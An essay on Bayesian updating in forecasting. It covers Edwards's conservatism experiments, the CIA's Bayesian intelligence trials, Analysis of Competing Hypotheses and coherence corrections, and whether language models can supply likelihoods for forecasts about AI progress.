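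Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, believed that people learn less from evidence than they could. He and a colleague showed people a bag of 1,000 poker chips that was either 60% blue and 40% red or the reverse. The researchers drew chips at random, put each one back, and asked after every draw how probable it was that the bag was mostly blue.

Every blue chip beyond the number of reds multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly blue by 1.5. Starting from even odds, a surplus of 25 blue chips makes the odds about 25,000 to 1, or 44 decibans. *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966) reports that people who had seen that much evidence still answered 80% to 90%, which is 6 to 9.5 decibans.

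Shanteau's bead experiment also showed this conservatism. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that paying people for accuracy reduced it but didn't remove it, and that it shrank as each draw became less informative. Most AI indicators are weak, so forecasters who follow them may be less conservative than the participants in the chip experiments.

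### Edwards's human-machine system

Edwards's remedy was to have people judge only the likelihood ratios and have a computer multiply them. CIA analysts later tried this approach.

His team first tried to estimate each likelihood separately and found it impossible. One invented report described a cake at a diplomatic reception, decorated with a flag and candied flowers. Specifying that the flowers were edelweiss would make the report less probable whether or not a war was coming. Irrelevant detail like this changes both likelihoods but not their ratio, so the team asked for ratios instead.

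In the main experiment, 34 students spent about ten hours learning about a fictional world of 1975 and the sensors that reported on it, and about six more learning their own group's method. They then read 18 series of 60 reports from spies, satellites and missile-warning radar, and judged whether any of five kinds of war was about to break out. All of them started with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each war. One group judged likelihood ratios for the computer to combine, and the other three combined the evidence in their heads:

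| What participants judged after each report | Movement for every 10 decibans in the likelihood-ratio group | Typical final odds when that group reached 99 to 1 for war |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of the report | 10 | 99 to 1 |
| Current odds of war | 4.2 | 4 to 1 |
| Current probability of war | 3.9 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Fair price for insurance against war | 2.7 | 1.9 to 1 |

The groups mostly agreed about which way the evidence pointed. The likelihood-ratio group gave a ratio close to 1 in about 90% of its judgements, and a ratio stronger than 2 to 1 in either direction in only about 2%. But it still gave six to ten times as many of these larger ratios as the other groups' changes of opinion implied, and the computer accumulated their effects.

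Edwards described his system as more than twice as efficient as its nearest rival, meaning that it reached more extreme odds from the same reports. The wars were fictional, so nobody could say which group was closest to the truth. In a smaller experiment with pairs of letters, which did have right answers, multiplying people's ratios worked far better than asking for their overall odds and gave results about as extreme as the correct ones. In two other studies, about where an enemy was aiming its bombs, combining people's likelihoods by Bayes' rule beat their direct estimates in the simple version but did slightly worse in a more complicated one.

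Edwards also tested whether people should see the running total while they judge ratios. Those who saw it moved only about 6.5 decibans for every 10 moved by those who didn't, apparently because they adjusted their ratios to get the total they wanted. The test had only 11 participants, but an AI forecaster can easily take the precaution of judging a new reading before looking up the current odds.

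### Was conservatism a mistake?

Chips drawn at random are conditionally independent and their colours are reported truthfully, but evidence outside the laboratory is often repetitive or unreliable. *The importance of being conservative* proves that people who ignore either problem are likely to reach odds that are too extreme. A habit of updating cautiously could therefore be sensible in ordinary life and look like an error only in the experiment.

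Suppose five news reports each seem to favour a take-off by a ratio of 3. A machine that multiplies the ratios would get 243. But if the reports overlap, so that each one after the first should count for a ratio of only 1.5, the correct total is about 15, and the machine would overstate the evidence sixteenfold. A conservative reader who takes in only half the apparent weight of evidence, measured in decibans, would get about 16, which is close to the correct total.

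Edwards knew about the problem and had his writers make successive reports as unrelated as possible. He conceded that this may have suited his system, and expected a smaller advantage with a story that unfolded over time. News about AI does unfold over time, so his numbers are a poor guide to how much a forecaster would gain from multiplying ratios. We also can't conclude from them that the more extreme forecast would be better.

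### The CIA's trials

The CIA tried the method on questions that were still open. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably attack China within a month. Six analysts from different offices began by putting the probability of an attack in September at 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40% and 85%, according to Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*.

Every week the analysts listed the events that had influenced them, including things that hadn't happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reserves. The organisers merged the lists and removed duplicates. Each analyst then estimated how likely each event was if an attack was coming and if it wasn't. They also gave the probability that the event had occurred, because they disagreed about some of the raw reports. A version of Bayes' rule turned these answers into a new probability of war, which the organisers compared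 with the analyst's intuitive estimate.

For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability was always lower than the intuitive one. No attack came, so the calculation did better. For the sixth, who had started at 85%, the calculated probability was always higher. This is weak evidence for the method, since anything that lowered the probability of war during a quiet month would have looked good. Zlotnick recognized that live tests are difficult because the status quo usually continues, so they rarely include the cases where a warning method has to work.

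The trial did make disagreements easier to trace. One analyst assigned likelihoods that made the Soviet premier's visit to Peking irrelevant, while another assigned likelihoods that made it a strong sign of peace. Before the trial, analysts had accused each other of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check whether this was true.

In the mid-1970s the CIA used the method for regular reports on Vietnam, the Sino-Soviet border and the Middle East. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example of how analysts scored an item, in this case a statement by Israel's finance minister that the country's economy was one of war and scarcity. An analyst might put the chance of this statement at 99% if Israel was planning to attack Syria within 30 days and at 80% if it wasn't. The ratio is 1.24, which raises a prior of 10% to 12%.

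An 80% chance of that exact remark is far too high if taken literally, as Edwards's team would have noticed. Only the ratio between the two percentages matters, but high percentages limit how large it can be. Someone who gives the item an 80% chance if there is no attack can't give it a ratio above 1.25 in favour of an attack, because the other probability can't exceed 100%. AI forecasters who score events as "likely" under every scenario will face the same limit.

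The resulting reports charted each probability as a line, with the spread of the analysts' estimates around it. The calculated probabilities moved away from 50% sooner and further than the analysts' intuitive ones. Analysts often found this unsettling at first, though Schweitzer writes that most later agreed with the result. Again, none of the wars the analysts were watching for broke out, so the only successful predictions were that a war would not happen.

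Some analysts also manipulated their likelihoods when they disliked where their line was heading. The organisers largely solved the problem by removing the names they had been printing beside the lines and adding a separate, signed chart for hunches. Anyone who publishes likelihoods for AI scenarios under their own name faces a similar temptation.

Old evidence was another difficulty. The hypotheses in each report covered the next 30 days, so they changed as the window moved forward. Schweitzer's team dropped old items and recalculated from the original priors. It occasionally updated those priors. Zlotnick gives the example of Soviet assurances in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was defensive. Even an honest assurance would be weak evidence of policy a few months later, because governments change their minds. A company's statement about its plans for AI research goes out of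 date in the same way.

### Why did the method stay marginal?

The CIA's director, William Colby, had suggested the Bayesian work. Heuer (1978), in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*, recalls that being able to say the director liked it "opened many doors—and minds". Analysts' usual reactions to such proposals ranged from scepticism to hostility, but they typically said afterwards that the work had been worthwhile. They saw each crisis as unique and distrusted models that simplified it. Heuer expected the narrative essay to remain the main form of intelligence estimate.

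The method was also slow and suited few questions. Reports reached readers at least three days after the analysts submitted their evidence, which was too late in a crisis. The method needed distinct hypotheses and a steady flow of information, and some analysts needed constant retraining to handle probabilities. These are good reasons for a busy office to give up the method, even if its forecasts were no worse than conventional ones.

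Most of these obstacles are smaller for AI forecasting today. Software can do the arithmetic and circulate the evidence in minutes, and there is plenty of news. But defining distinct scenarios is still just as hard.

### Tables of evidence and corrected probabilities

Heuer's later manual taught Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH, which doesn't use likelihoods. Analysts draw up a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. They rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2, then add up only the negative ratings. The total ignores evidence in a hypothesis's favour, so a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one rated 0, 0, 0, 1 and −1.

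British and American intelligence agencies taught analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for years with little evidence that it worked. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* cites a 2018 experiment by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, who gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer. A man belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe, how common 12 characteristics were in each, such as speaking a certain language, and which of these characteristics the man had. Half of the analysts had just learned ACH and had to use it.

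The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The ACH group's answers were off by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 21 for the other group, though a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. ACH helped analysts recognise which characteristics were informative, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate.

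The researchers then corrected the answers without asking the analysts anything more. If someone's probabilities are 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, they add up to 120%, so subtracting 5 points from each gives the closest set that adds up to 100%. These corrections cut the analysts' average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging all 50 corrected answers cut it to 9. Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, because averaging pulls extreme numbers towards the middle. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which didn't happen with random answers.

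The correction would work for AI scenarios too, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Suppose a forecaster gives take-off a 40% chance, continued progress 60% and slowdown 50%. Subtracting a third of the excess over 100% from each leaves about 23%, 43% and 33%. If exactly one of these comes true, the total squared error falls by 0.083, whichever one it is. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* likewise found that making judgements coherent always improved accuracy. Giving more weight to people whose answers are coherent is less safe, because Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found that it sometimes made the combined forecast less accurate.

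None of this tests explicit likelihoods, but *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) does, by comparing ACH with a method that breaks Bayes' rule into separate steps. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people handle overlapping evidence, while correcting and averaging their judgments again brought large gains. This is the most direct evidence that working through Bayes' rule does not by itself improve forecasts. It leaves open whether people would do better with good likelihoods and a computer to combine them.

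### Do forecasters update as they said they would?

Forecasters often say in advance how an AI event would change their minds. To test whether they are right, researchers need each person's forecast before the event, the forecast they expected to make if it happened, and the forecast they made afterward. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a 2025 question to its AI panel for the first time. The two sets of answers show how opinions changed, but not whether panelists changed their minds as they had planned.

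Even with all three numbers, the comparison is difficult. Suppose a panelist gives transformative AI by 2040 a 25% chance and says a certain breakthrough would raise this to 40%. The breakthrough happens, and a year later the panelist says 30%. The panelist's earlier answers implied a change of 3.0 decibans, but the actual change was 1.1. The panelist may have been conservative, or other news during the year may have lowered the estimate. Asking again within days of the breakthrough would leave less time for other news to affect the answer.

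Group averages can also hide differences in how much individuals should update. Forecasters expected scores of around 90% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in 2025, but the best result was about 80%. Epoch AI argued in its review that forecasters as a whole shouldn't update much on this, but that some individuals should because they held different beliefs about what the score would mean.

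The CIA's 1969 trial was close to a test of this kind. Five analysts lowered their intuitive probability of war by less than their own likelihoods implied, as Edwards would have predicted. The trial involved six people and one crisis, so it is only weak evidence about how AI forecasters behave.

### Can language models supply the likelihoods?

Language models could take over either half of Edwards's system, and they have become good at the computer's half, which is applying Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed the rule more closely. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on invented classes of protein, so that they couldn't rely on anything they had memorised. Models that answered without reasoning broke Bayes' rule, but reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities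 and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

The invented proteins came with fixed probabilities, as Edwards's chips did. In a forecast about AI, somebody has to supply those probabilities, and a model can supply bad ones that are still coherent. It could give the 40-hour milestone a 60% chance under fast progress and 15% under slow progress, or 30% under both. Either pair is coherent, but the second would make the milestone worthless as an indicator.

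Coherence is still worth checking, because an incoherent set of likelihoods must contain a mistake. *BASIL* (2025) does this by asking a model for its prior, the likelihood of the evidence if a claim is true and if it is false, and its posterior, then comparing that posterior with the one Bayes' rule gives. Filbry and colleagues also ask a model related questions in separate chats, where it can't adjust one answer to fit another. A forecaster could likewise estimate the likelihood of each possible reading of an AI indicator separately, then check whether the likelihoods add up to 100% under each scenario.

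Models' records on ordinary forecasting questions give some indirect evidence of how good their likelihoods are. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems on questions about events from January to May 2026. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters on its own benchmark. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, disputes what part of that benchmark measures. For some questions, the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price, and after allowing for the number of forecasters tested (527), Dominus found none that had reliably beaten that price. A model can therefore score well on those questions by staying close to the market. It couldn't do the same when estimating the chance of a 40-hour time horizon in a world heading for slow progress, unless there were a market on that too.
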